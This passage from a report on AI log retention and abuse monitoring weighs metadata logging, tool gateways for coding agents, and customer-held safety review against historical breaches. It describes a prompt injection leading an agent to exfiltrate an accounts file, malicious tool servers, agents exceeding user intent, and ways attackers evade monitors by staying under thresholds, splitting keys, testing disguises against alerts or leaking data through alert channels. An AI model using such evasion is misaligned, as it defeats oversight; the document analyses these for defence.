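With D = 14, the median in Mandiant's report, the intruder could collect 44 days of prompts under the longer rule and 17 under the shorter one, so a tenfold cut in retention reduces the number of days exposed by a factor of only 2.6. For example, Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) describes an open server at the AI app company Vyro AI that held only two to seven days of logs, including 116 gigabytes of user logs. But Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* notes that search engines may have indexed the server as early as February, so someone who kept returning could have collected months of logs.

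Counting records also understates the danger from a single secret, because one password can be enough to get further into the bank's systems. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a working password. A thief with 1.5 million prompts would expect to find about 15 passwords. A thief with 150,000 would expect 1.5, and would have about a 78% chance of finding at least one. Removing secrets before storage may therefore protect the bank more than deleting prompts sooner.

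Shorter retention also limits which attacks an operator can detect. In the earlier example, one user in 10,000 was an attacker and each suspicious request had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If a user sends one such request a day, and the requests are independent, an operator with 30 days of records can combine 30 of them. The combined likelihood ratio is 1.5³⁰, or about 190,000, which gives a 95% probability that the user is an attacker. An operator with three days of records gets a ratio of 3.4 and a probability of about 0.03%. The operator can't find a pattern that takes longer than the retention period T to appear unless it keeps a score or summary after deleting the text.

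### Wiretap systems

Telephone companies build wiretap functions into their networks so that police with a warrant can listen to a suspect's calls. In 2004 and 2005 somebody used these functions to spy on the Greek government. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstruct the case from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

Vodafone Greece routed calls through Ericsson switches, whose wiretap function could copy a call to a police telephone line. A separate management program listed the taps that police had requested. Comparing that list with the active taps would reveal any tap without a request. A software upgrade in early 2003 installed the wiretap function even though Vodafone hadn't bought the management program, so the network could tap calls but lacked the usual way to audit the taps.

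In August 2004 the intruders planted software in the switches. It altered 29 of the system's roughly 1,760 blocks of code, started taps directly and sent copies of the calls to mobile phones that the intruders controlled. It hid its own blocks from the list of running programs. An intruder could type an innocent-looking command followed by six spaces to switch off both the command log and the alarm that should have signalled that the log was off. The intruders tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, several ministers and an employee of the US embassy.

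The attackers revealed their presence in January 2005, when an update to their software stopped some text messages from being delivered. Ericsson investigated the fault and found the bugged numbers in copies of the switches' memory that the system saved at regular intervals. A sealed AI server would not keep diagnostic records of this kind.

The switches kept their command logs for only five days to leave disk space for billing data. During the investigation, Vodafone upgraded two access servers and wiped their logs, then destroyed a visitors' book when its six-month retention period ended. It had also removed the rogue software as soon as it could, which gave the intruders warning to turn off their phones before anyone could locate them. Greece's communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million. End-to-end encryption would have protected the calls inside the switches, but as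 Prevelakis and Spinellis point out, it would also have made legal wiretaps very difficult.

The United States has required its carriers to support court-authorised wiretaps since 1994. In 2024 investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, had broken into several of these carriers. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement quoted by TechTarget that the hackers had copied information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. According to The Record, the group also stole vast amounts of data on who was contacting whom, when and where, and intercepted some calls and texts. Its targets included officials from both presidential campaigns.

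Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence than the Greek case that wiretap systems make networks less safe. Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) quotes a senior FBI official describing the intercept systems as one target among several. The hackers had already entered the carriers' networks by other routes and would probably have stolen the call records anyway. Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* reports that operators struggled to remove them from devices with limited logging. In 2025 CISA and its partners advised organisations facing such groups to centralise their logs. That should help investigators, but it also creates another store of data to protect.

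### Monitoring software

A monitoring program usually needs wide access to the systems it watches, so an attacker who takes it over gets that access too. Orion, made by the US company SolarWinds, monitored the health of business and government networks and often held passwords for the equipment on those networks. In 2020 hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence added a back door to Orion's updates before SolarWinds signed them. About 18,000 customers installed an infected update, and the hackers went on to exploit roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies among them.

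Access control gave these customers little protection against the update, because it came from the right supplier with a valid signature. The security company FireEye eventually discovered the campaign after an alert about an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. Customers could have limited the damage by blocking Orion's connections to unknown internet addresses, since it had little need for them.

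A 2021 flaw in Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to write their logs, let attackers run code on a server through the text it logged. If that text contained a certain kind of expression, vulnerable versions looked up the expression's value, and the lookup could fetch and run code from another computer. An attacker could put such an expression in a username or a web request and wait for the server to log it. US officials estimated that hundreds of millions of devices were vulnerable.

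Protecting the stored logs would not have prevented the harm from the Log4j flaw, which happened while the program was writing them. Companies could fix the flaw and keep logging once they had found every copy of Log4j inside other software. The case supports using simple logging code that treats incoming text purely as data, rather than recording less.

Attackers can also steal data from outside analytics services. OpenAI used Mixpanel to measure how people used the website for its API. In November 2025, attackers stole data from Mixpanel that included OpenAI customers' names and email addresses but no chats. OpenAI's *Mixpanel incident* reports that the company stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its other suppliers.

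### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court order can expose stored data without any security failure, and can also stop the operator from deleting it. The preservation order in the New York Times case, issued in May 2025, covered ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The court lifted the order in October, effective 26 September, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved.

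The order took control of T, the retention time in the exposure formula, away from OpenAI. A store that normally held 30 days of deleted chats could have grown to about 166 days' worth by late September, giving a thief more than five times as much to steal. OpenAI kept this data separate and restricted it to a small legal and security team, and nobody has reported a breach of it.

The court also ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026. The newspapers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. Most of the users in the sample had nothing to do with the dispute, but the court could require OpenAI to hand over their conversations because the company had stored them.

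### Customers who couldn't see a break-in

The 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud email shows the danger of keeping too few records. A group linked to China obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge tokens, the signed messages that prove a user has logged in. It then read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone, according to the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board.

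Microsoft's systems accepted the tokens as genuine. The State Department noticed the intrusion in June, about a month after it began, because it paid for a premium licence that logged each time a program opened a message, and its staff had written an alert for unusual entries in that log. Customers with cheaper licences didn't get the log, so they couldn't have detected the intruders this way. After criticism from CISA and others, Microsoft made more of its logs available at no extra charge and extended their standard retention period from 90 days to 180.

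Microsoft never established how the group got the signing key. It first suggested that the key had ended up in a crash dump, which engineers had moved to a less protected network for debugging, but later reported that it had found no such dump. It couldn't check what the group had taken from that network because the relevant logs had expired.

The log that exposed the intruders recorded which program had opened which message, but not the text of the messages. An attacker who copied the log would have learned much less than one who copied the mailboxes.

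## Watching tool calls, credentials and traffic instead of content

The bank can monitor its coding agent much as the State Department monitored its mailboxes, by recording metadata (which program did what to which system) without keeping the text. It can collect this metadata wherever an agent uses a tool, a credential or the network.

### One tool call through a gateway

Suppose a programmer asks the agent why some test payments are failing, and the model decides to look in the test database. A model can't open a database itself, so it writes a request that names a tool and gives its arguments, in this case a query. Many agents send such requests using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The bank routes them through a tool gateway, a separate server between its agents and their tools:

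1. The agent sends its request to the gateway and proves its identity with a cryptographic key of its own.
2. The gateway looks for the agent in a register of approved agents and refuses the request if the agent isn't there.
3. The gateway checks permissions. This agent may read the test database for this programmer, but not the live one.
4. The gateway records the call in a log that the agent can't alter.
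5. The gateway adds the database password, which the agent never holds, and passes the call on.
6. When the database answers, the gateway records whether the call succeeded and how much data came back, then forwards the answer to the agent.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends most of these measures, including separate keys for each agent, a central decision on every request and no write access to logs.

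The gateway records each call before passing it on, so even a call that crashes the database is logged. The bank also has to decide what the gateway does when the log is unavailable. If it refuses every call, a full disk can stop the programmers' work, but if it lets calls through, an intruder can disable the log first and go unrecorded. The bank might reasonably refuse calls to live systems and allow calls to test systems.

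Keeping the password in the gateway limits what a thief can take from a laptop, because the agent's key works only through the gateway, where the bank can cancel it. But the gateway holds the passwords for every tool, so it is as attractive a target as SolarWinds' Orion was.

The bank can't assume its tools already do any of this. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that the standard leaves logging and identity checks largely to whoever implements it, and that many implementations log nothing or only minimal metadata. It adds that security proxies designed for MCP are still immature.

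### Why the recorder sits outside the agent

Coding agents can report their own tool calls. For example, according to OpenObserve's *Claude Code tracing*, Claude Code sends an event when a tool finishes that records the tool's name, whether it succeeded and how long it took. But this event comes from the program the bank wants to monitor, so malware that takes over the agent can suppress or falsify it.

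Even an uncompromised agent's own log omits much of what happens. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command is enough to escape logging inside the agent. If the agent runs a build script, its log may contain one entry for the script, even though the script starts twenty programs, opens hundreds of files and contacts an outside server.

AgentSight instead records from the operating system, using the Linux kernel's eBPF feature to follow the agent and every program it starts. Three coding tasks, each run three times, took between 0.4% and 4.9% longer with AgentSight running. Part of AgentSight relies on kprobes, so it wouldn't fully work on a server in lockdown's confidentiality mode.

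A network proxy can also record what the agent's scripts do. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the network rules for Codex, its coding agent, cover scripts and other programs that the agent's commands start. On a programmer's own computer, network access for these commands is off by default. The NSA recommends an outgoing proxy that allows only listed addresses and methods. The tool gateway depends on such a restriction, because an agent that can connect directly to the database can bypass the gateway.

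The agent's own reports are still useful for comparison with the gateway's records. If the agent reports 40 tool calls in a session and the gateway recorded 43, somebody should investigate the other three. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes an identifier that links every event triggered by one prompt in Cowork, another of its agents. If the agent passed such an identifier to the gateway, the gateway could use it to match the two sets of records.

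### What to record and what to leave out

For the database query, the gateway might keep this:

| Field | Example | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:07 | Match the call to other logs |
| Identity | Agent 17, its programmer, the session number | Find whose access to cancel |
| Tool | Database query | Separate reading from writing or deleting |
| Destination | Test database | Spot a system the agent has never used |
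| Size | 300 bytes out, 40 kilobytes back | Notice bulk copying |
| Result | Allowed, succeeded, 0.2 seconds | Find repeated failures and refusals |

The gateway would not record the prompt, the query text or the returned rows. It should also leave out free-form error messages, which often contain the input that caused them. For web addresses, it should record only the host name, since the rest may contain search terms or a password.

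Records like these are small. A thousand sessions a day, each with 300 tool calls at 200 bytes a call, produce 60 megabytes a day, or about 22 gigabytes a year. A thief would also gain less from them than from stored prompts. The bank can therefore delete prompts after a few days but keep these records for a year, which is long enough to detect some patterns that take months to appear.

The NSA recommends recording more, including the exact parameters of every tool call and, where feasible, hashes of the results. An investigator would want the parameters because they would show which customers' records the query was for. But parameters often contain content. A shell tool takes the whole command as a parameter, and a file-writing tool may take an entire source file. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel agent program that books a flight correctly while its logging system stores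 the customer's card number and security code in plain text.

The bank could log only parameters whose values come from a fixed list, such as the name of a database table, and send the full arguments to a restricted store that it empties after a few days. It could log each result as a keyed hash, a fingerprint that nobody can compute without a secret key. A thief who copied the log but not the key couldn't use it to test guesses at the results.

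### Signals and their innocent causes

The operator can collect every signal in this table without storing prompts, but innocent activity can also produce each one.

| Signal | Who can see it | Misuse it can reveal | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key used from a new place or at an odd hour | Provider, cloud host | A thief using a copied key | A business trip, or a scheduled job that moved to another data centre |
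| A sudden rise in requests | Provider, gateway | A thief running up costs, or someone copying the model | A deadline, or an agent stuck repeating a failed call |
| Usage that stays just below a limit | Provider | Slow extraction that avoids the alarm | Software that slows down to respect the limit |
| Many refusals | Provider | Repeated jailbreak attempts | Authorised security testing, or an overcautious filter |
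| A new destination | Gateway, network proxy | An agent sending data to an attacker | A new supplier or software package |
| Wider permissions | The bank's login system | An intruder preparing to reach live data | A programmer who changed teams |

Suspicious traffic often has an innocent cause. The NSA notes that attacks that overload a server with complex tasks are hard to distinguish from legitimate heavy use. Zheng and colleagues' research agent kept calling a search tool with the same incorrect arguments and getting the same error. Someone who saw only its request counts could mistake it for an attacker.

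The refusal count is only partly free of content, because a classifier has to read each prompt before it can refuse one.

Signals become more useful when each key has a narrow purpose. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends a unique access token for each application, with the fewest privileges it needs. A key that 500 programmers share has no usual location or hours, but a key for one nightly job should be used from one machine at the same time each night.

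Combining signals reduces false alarms. Suppose the bank has 1,000 keys, and on any given day 1% of them appear at a new address and 2% show an unusual rise in requests, all for innocent reasons. An alarm on new addresses alone would go off 10 times a day, and an alarm on request rises alone would go off 20 times. If the two signals were independent, an alarm that required both would go off for 0.01 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 0.2 keys a day, or about once every five days. The real number would be higher because the signals aren't fully independent. For example, a team that moves a large job to a new cloud machine triggers both.

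Requiring two signals also makes it easier for a careful thief to stay hidden. Even with a single threshold, a thief can make some requests without setting off the alarm. If a key normally makes 500 requests a day and the alarm goes off at 1,000, a thief can add 499 a day undetected, or more than 10,000 over three weeks.

The order of tool calls can reveal misuse that isn't visible in any single call. The NSA describes a tool for the code-hosting site GitHub that could be given access to all of a user's private and public repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could then read private material and publish it in a public repository. Both calls pass a permission check, but the gateway's log would show a private read followed by a public write in the same session. A programmer releasing open-source code produces the same sequence, so the gateway could require a person's approval for the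 write.

The gateway can also check whether a tool has changed since the bank approved it. The NSA describes a demonstration involving WhatsApp in which a malicious tool server offered a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to a malicious one after its second use. The gateway could hash each tool's description at approval and block the tool if the hash changed. Ordinary updates to the description would also trigger the block, and someone would have to review them.

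### What online services learned from metadata

Messaging services dealt with this problem before AI providers did, because end-to-end encryption keeps them from reading users' messages. *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) surveyed online services in 2021 about how they detect abuse. Thirteen people from 11 organisations responded, including staff at WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. All 13 services accepted abuse reports, nine used metadata and nine scanned content automatically. The nine that used metadata all looked at account names, network addresses and how often an account did something. They all used it against spam and bots, but only two used it against hate speech and one against self-harm.

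The survey's respondents also chose the method they considered most useful against each of 12 kinds of abuse. This table shows how many chose each method for four of those kinds.

| Type of abuse | Content scanning | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse images | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bots | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Harassment | 1 | 1 | 7 |

User reports ranked first for nine of the 12 types of abuse, and metadata never ranked first outright. Pfefferkorn concludes that encryption may harm abuse detection much less than governments assume, except for child abuse images and a few other categories.

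The survey had a small sample, mostly the author's professional contacts, and didn't define "most useful". It also gave a link-sharing site with 2,000 monthly users the same weight as WhatsApp with two billion. Among the ten large services, metadata came first for spam, bots and misinformation, but with only three votes each. Metadata therefore seems to work best against large-scale automated activity, which includes much of what a thief does with a stolen AI key.

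The result for user reports applies less well to AI models. When someone harasses another person, the victim can report the message to the provider, which can then read it. Someone who asks an AI model for malware and receives it has no reason to report it. Child abuse images may present a similar problem, since some recipients want them, although Pfefferkorn says it isn't clear how much of the low score this explains. An AI provider can still accept reports from outside victims, such as a company under attack, but these arrive after the harm has begun.

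### Abuse prevention under private inference

A provider may eventually have to rely on metadata because it has no way to read prompts at all. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, work on a method that splits each prompt between two servers. The user's device turns every number x in the encoded prompt into two shares,

x = x₀ + x₁ mod 2ⁿ,

where x₀ is random. It sends one share to each server. Either share alone looks like random noise, but the servers can run the model together without reconstructing the prompt. The prompt stays private as long as the two servers don't pool their shares.

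The method is still too slow for a coding agent. Processing 128 tokens with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took about 1.1 seconds and required the servers to exchange 0.78 gigabytes of data. But the best comparable system was slower, and this method cut its time by about 25%. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper private inference "may complicate monitoring and abuse prevention". As partial remedies, they suggest authenticated access control, rate limits, and checks on the model's output at approved points where somebody is meant to see it.

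The provider could apply the access checks and rate limits without reading any content. These would help against a thief with a stolen key, or someone who needs millions of answers to copy the model. Checking outputs requires reading content, which only a party entitled to the answer can do. If the bank receives its agents' answers at a central server, it can check them there for signs that an employee is misusing the model. This check would not stop a criminal who is the provider's direct customer, because the criminal would be the one doing the checking.

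### What the metadata can't show

Suppose someone with a valid account asks how to grow a dangerous bacterium. The record shows one request of ordinary length, sent from the usual address in the afternoon, with no tool calls. A student's question about yoghurt cultures could leave the same record, except for patterns in packet sizes like those used in the Whisper Leak attack. Padding is meant to hide those patterns. Rate limits don't help, because one answer may be enough. To stop such requests, a provider needs something that reads the text, at least while it processes the request.

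Metadata is more informative about agents, since an agent that does damage usually has to open files, run programs or contact other machines. But OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* observes that traditional security logs mostly record what happened and leave defenders to work out why. Zheng and colleagues argue that an agent writing a data analysis script looks the same to a system-level monitor as a hijacked agent writing malware. Their tool, AgentSight, therefore also captures the agent's prompts and the model's replies by attaching to the encryption software on the agent's machine, where the text is still readable. A second AI model then compares what the agent was asked to do with what it did.

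In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to read a system file that lists user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and the second model correctly identified them as an attack. A simpler monitor might have caught this attack too, because building a program rarely involves sending that file to an unfamiliar address. It would probably have missed an agent that added a back door to payment code it had been asked to edit, because the file, tool and destination would all have been expected. The paper reports case studies but no detection or false alarm rates, so it doesn't show how often reading the prompts catches an attack that a simpler monitor would miss.

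Metadata can also be sensitive. Of the nine services in Pfefferkorn's survey that used metadata, five drew on users' social connections and three on their gender. The bank's gateway log would show which employees work at night, and a sudden series of connections to another company's servers could reveal a planned merger. An intruder could learn from the log which agents can reach live systems and how much activity passes without an alarm. Zhang and colleagues recommend monitoring access to the logs too, for example to catch an employee who keeps looking up one user's tool records.

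## Automated review of data the customer holds

To catch an attacker whose requests look harmless one at a time, a provider has to read many of them together. Metadata can't replace the text, and customers like the bank don't want the provider to keep that text. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic arrived at nearly the same compromise. The customer keeps the conversations, and the provider's software reads them and outputs only a short alert. OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, twelve weeks after it introduced its 30-day retention rule, and opened a public beta in November.

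Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes discussions with more than 100 customers, including the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Most accepted the case for monitoring but did not want Anthropic to store their data. When a bank lets another company hold its data, it has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Some material, such as privileged legal documents, may be open only to the bank's own cleared staff. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Wells Fargo security chief Munish Kumar Sharma says the bank helped shape the system because its industry needed it.

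### From request to alert

Both systems follow roughly the same steps:

1. A request reaches the provider. The usual filters check it in isolation, and the model answers.
2. The conversation goes into encrypted storage under the customer's control.
3. The provider's review software decrypts the conversation and reads it together with earlier ones.
4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it issues an alert.
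5. The customer's staff open the stored conversations and decide what happened.

The main differences are in who runs the review and who hears about the result.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where conversations are stored | The customer's own cloud account | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer |
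| Who runs the review software | Anthropic, or the cloud host on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments | OpenAI |
| What the alert contains | A "Safety Case" without prompts or responses | Category and severity for OpenAI, a full alert for the customer |
| Who can act on it | The customer | The customer and OpenAI |

Anthropic's software reads a rolling window of traffic, dropping the oldest conversations as new ones arrive. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the software can also flag an agent that goes beyond its user's intentions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. The customer can collect a Safety Case from its cloud storage or through an API and pass it to the system where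 its security staff already receive alerts.

In the version for zero data retention (ZDR) customers, OpenAI requires customers to set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. Under a separate option, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI appears to store the conversations under the customer's keys. The Next Web notes that neither option covers consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had ZDR.

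OpenAI's exception for suspected child abuse images still applies. Staff review those images, so an OpenAI employee may see a hospital's medical photograph if the classifier wrongly flags it.

Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a bank that stores its own data but leaves Anthropic's human review on has a much weaker guarantee than one that turns it off. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the cloud host bills the customer for storage and for every read. If the bank's 50,000 daily prompts average 32 kilobytes each, they total 1.6 gigabytes a day, or 48 gigabytes in a 30-day window. If the review software rereads the whole window every day, the bank pays for 48 gigabytes of reading a day. The software could instead read only the new conversations and keep notes on the older ones, but those notes would be sensitive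 too.

The bank also loses some features. Anthropic says that under the ZDR version of the system, its batch request service rejects new jobs and agents that run on Anthropic's own servers don't start. A customer-held key also disables a feature that forces the newest models to answer in a fixed format. These blocks make the limits obvious, but file uploads can still fall outside the arrangement unnoticed, as they can under ordinary ZDR.

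### The stolen key under both systems

Suppose the thief copies the bank's access key and spends three weeks asking for help breaking into another company. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the thief's requests arrive under the bank's account, so Anthropic should place them in the bank's storage with the account's other conversations. The bank then has a copy of what the thief asked, which it could not get under ordinary ZDR.

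In the earlier example, 20 weakly suspicious requests raised the probability of an attack to 25%. Suppose the review software also detects that the requests look nothing like the bank's usual work, and that this is ten times more likely if the key has been stolen than if it hasn't. The odds of an attack rise from about 1:3 to about 10:3, or a probability of 77%, which is high enough to justify waking someone.

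With Anthropic's system, the bank receives a Safety Case, finds the conversations in its own storage, and asks the programmer who owns the key about them. If the programmer has never heard of the other company, the bank cancels the key. With OpenAI's system, the bank receives the full alert and can do the same, while OpenAI learns only the account name, the type of activity and how serious it looks. OpenAI can use this to decide whether to act itself, which could matter if the theft is detected on a Saturday night when nobody at the bank is reading alerts. But OpenAI would have little information to act on, and suspending the whole account would stop a few hundred innocent agent sessions as well as the thief.

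The bank must also protect a new store of data, which holds 1.5 million prompts in a 30-day window. Under Anthropic's June rule, Anthropic would have held this store, and under ordinary ZDR it would not have existed. When customers hold their own prompts, an attacker who breaks into Anthropic no longer finds every customer's prompts in one place. But the review software must be able to read all the customers' stores, so an attacker who takes it over could collect prompts from many customers at once.

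### What stops someone changing the review software

Customer-held keys protect the stored conversations from anyone who copies the disk. They give much less protection from the review software, because that software must decrypt the text to look for misuse. An employee, an intruder or a government with power over the provider could change the software to search for merger plans instead of malware.

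Both companies' answers are mostly about which people can read the content. OpenAI states that its staff have no copy of the customer's keys and can't see the content even after an alert. Pogorelec reports that only automated monitoring systems on Anthropic's side can read conversations, that neither Anthropic's nor the cloud host's staff can review them, and that nobody trains models or classifiers on them. These rules would stop a curious employee from browsing, but the bank can't tell from them what the automated system is doing with its permission to read.

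The bank has some evidence of its own, because it controls the storage and can log each time somebody opens a file there. If the software normally reads 1.6 gigabytes a day and reads 48 one night, the bank can ask why or withdraw the key. But the bank can't tell from the log whether the software was searching for malware or for merger plans, since both searches read the same files.

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, who considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible and sees verification as the hard part. One way to verify it would be to run the review inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and use attestation, so that the bank's key service could release the key only to a machine running an approved version of the software. Neither company's launch announcement describes such a check, and OpenAI left the technical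 detail to a later white paper.

Even with attestation, somebody has to approve each new version of the review software. Tetali, of OpenAI, lists software updates among the difficulties of such designs. A provider that discovers a new attack wants every customer's software to recognise it by the next day. If the bank takes ten days to check the update, it goes without the new protection for that time, but the check has little value if the bank approves every update immediately.

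Much of the review software is also likely to consist of AI models, which are harder to check. An auditor can read ordinary source code and find a line that searches for merger plans, but nobody can reliably do this with billions of model weights. The attestation would show that the weights had changed, but an outsider couldn't tell whether the change had only improved malware detection.

If the bank insisted that the review software's measurement appear in a public log of approved versions, it would at least be risky for the provider to give the bank a different version from everyone else's. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes a related flaw that the security company Trail of Bits found in Meta's sealed AI service. A malicious server could identify users by giving each one a different encryption key. Apple prevents this by listing its keys in a public log, so that everyone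 can check that they received the same ones.

### How much the alerts can give away

If the bank can't fully check the software, it can still limit what the software is able to send out. Suppose an alert has one of 8 categories and one of 4 severities, and a review can also end with no alert. That makes

8 × 4 + 1 = 33

possible signals. (OpenAI's real list may be longer or shorter.) Each signal can carry at most log₂ 33, or about 5 bits, but the bits add up, as they do with alerts sent through a data diode. After 10,000 reviews they come to about 50,000 bits, or 6.3 kilobytes, enough for nearly 200 encryption keys of 256 bits each.

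To use up that allowance, the altered software would have to raise an alert after 97% of reviews, and the bank would notice. A limit on alerts therefore helps a great deal. If the software may raise at most 100 alerts in 10,000 reviews, it can choose which 100 reviews to flag and which of the 32 alerts to attach to each. The total is

log₂[C(10,000, 100) × 32¹⁰⁰] ≈ 800 + 500 = 1,300 bits,

where C(10,000, 100) is the number of ways to choose 100 reviews out of 10,000. That is about 160 bytes, still enough for five encryption keys.

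Most of those 1,300 bits come from the choice of reviews. If OpenAI received only a table of the number of alerts of each kind at the end of the period, the software could send at most about 100 bits, less than half a key. But then OpenAI could no longer act on a serious alert the same night. A sensible compromise might be to send the most severe alerts immediately and put the rest in the table.

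These figures limit how much data can get out, but even a small amount can do harm. A genuine alert marked "biological, high" could reveal a drug company's secret project, and a sudden run of cyber alerts from the bank could reveal that the bank is investigating a break-in. Anthropic's design exposes less of this kind of information because its alerts go to the customer.

### When the customer is the attacker

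Sending alerts to the customer works well if the culprit is a thief, a rogue employee or a misbehaving agent. The bank wants to stop all three, and it knows better than any provider what its staff should be doing. But if the customer is a company set up by a criminal group, the alert goes to the criminals.

Automated review may even help attackers who can see its alerts. Suppose one in ten ways of disguising an attack gets past the review. A group that sees its own alerts can try one disguise after another, and has an 88% chance of finding one that works within 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). On average, the group would set off nine alerts first. OpenAI would receive a signal for each one and could close the account long before the ninth. In Anthropic's published description, the alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff "take it from there", with no mention of a copy for Anthropic's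 own investigators.

Anthropic's filters still check each request as it arrives, and only eligible organisations can use the system. The customers it names are banks, payment companies and large software firms, which have little reason to run a hacking campaign and a lot to lose from one. Whether the design remains safe will depend on how carefully Anthropic checks later applicants, because a front company may look respectable. The campaigns to copy Claude used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

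Anthropic might also use its two-year exception for flagged content, but its documentation is unclear about whether that exception covers customers with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. If it does, Anthropic could investigate a dishonest customer, but there would be a large exception to the promise that the data stays with the customer. The bank should settle this in its contract.

A dishonest customer could also delete conversations before the software reads them, or withdraw the key. The provider can detect simple deletion by comparing the number of requests it answered with the number of conversations in storage. If it answered 5,000 requests and finds only 4,900 conversations, 100 are missing. It can also refuse to serve a customer whose storage stops working. Anthropic's API already rejects requests to its most capable models from organisations whose retention settings don't meet its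 rules.

### Attacks spread over several customers

As in the earlier example, a thief who divides the work among keys from five companies leaves only weak evidence on each. If the review software reads one customer's storage at a time, it finds little wrong with any of the five.

Both companies know about this problem. OpenAI mentions attackers who coordinate across accounts, and Anthropic gives the need to connect data "across time and accounts" as a reason for storing it. Neither company explains in its announcement whether the software can compare different customers' conversations. Many customers would object to such comparisons, since their prompts would pass through the same analysis as a competitor's.

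OpenAI could try to spot the pattern in the signals alone. Suppose it has 10,000 business customers, and innocent work at each one triggers a low-severity cyber alert once every 100 days. OpenAI then receives about 100 such alerts a day, and that number typically varies by about 10 in either direction by chance. Five extra alerts from the stolen keys would be too few to notice.

The signals would be more useful if each one included a short fingerprint of the target, such as a 32-bit keyed hash of the address the attacker asked about. Five alerts from five customers with the same fingerprint would stand out, because two unrelated targets would almost never match. But the fingerprint would raise the capacity of an alert from 5 bits to about 37, giving altered software far more room to smuggle data out. The provider would have to weigh that risk against the risk of missing an attack spread across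 several customers.

Account patterns may offer an easier way to detect stolen keys. The provider still sees where each request comes from, so without reading any text it can notice when one computer uses the keys of five unrelated companies, though a careful thief will avoid this by using a separate computer for each key.

Attacks that use several clouds also remain hard to detect, because Amazon and Google run their own reviews and someone would have to compare their results with Anthropic's.

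### Appeals without the conversation

Suppose the bank hires a team to test its defences, and the team's questions trigger an alert for a serious cyberattack. OpenAI restricts the account. The bank reads the conversations, sees what happened and asks OpenAI to lift the restriction. The employee who handles the request has only the alert's category, its severity and the bank's explanation.

OpenAI answers that the customer can choose to share the relevant content. This should work for the testing team, since the bank can send the conversations and the contract for the test. It works less well if the flagged conversation contains a client's legal documents, which the bank may have no right to show anyone. An honest bank protecting its client's secrets would refuse, and so would a criminal with something to hide. If OpenAI treats refusal as suspicious, it penalizes the bank for protecting its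 client, but if it doesn't, the criminal can easily use confidentiality as an excuse.

The customer also chooses what to share. It could leave out harmful conversations or edit the text before sending it. OpenAI has no original to compare the copy with, so it would need some other way to check that the copy is complete and unaltered, such as a fingerprint of each conversation recorded when it took place.

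Customers have less to appeal against under Anthropic's system because they decide what to do about a flag. Anthropic acknowledges that a human reviewer still helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms, but it has moved this job to the customer. This suits a bank with a large security team, while a small clinic may have nobody qualified to read the alert. CBINEWS reports that Gogia likewise argues that OpenAI's zero data retention only relocates the work of investigation.

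### What is known about detection rates

Neither company's launch announcement gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate, and neither does Pogorelec's account of the November beta. The investigators who pieced together the attacks in Anthropic's September report could read the conversations and compare different customers. Nobody outside the two companies can yet say how much of the same activity an automated review would catch.

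OpenAI has shown that it can publish such results. In November OpenAI (2026) released a model card for a classifier that detects child abuse images, with tests on prepared data and in live use, and a discussion of precision. However, OpenAI doesn't identify this classifier as part of Private Safety Processing, and recognising one image is easier than recognising a campaign across hundreds of conversations.

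The design makes the figures harder to produce. When staff could read flagged conversations, they could count the mistaken alerts, but now only the customer can tell which alerts are mistaken. A customer could send back one bit for each alert, "real" or "false", without revealing any text, and the provider could add up the answers. Dishonest customers would always answer "false", but the average should still be useful if most customers are honest.

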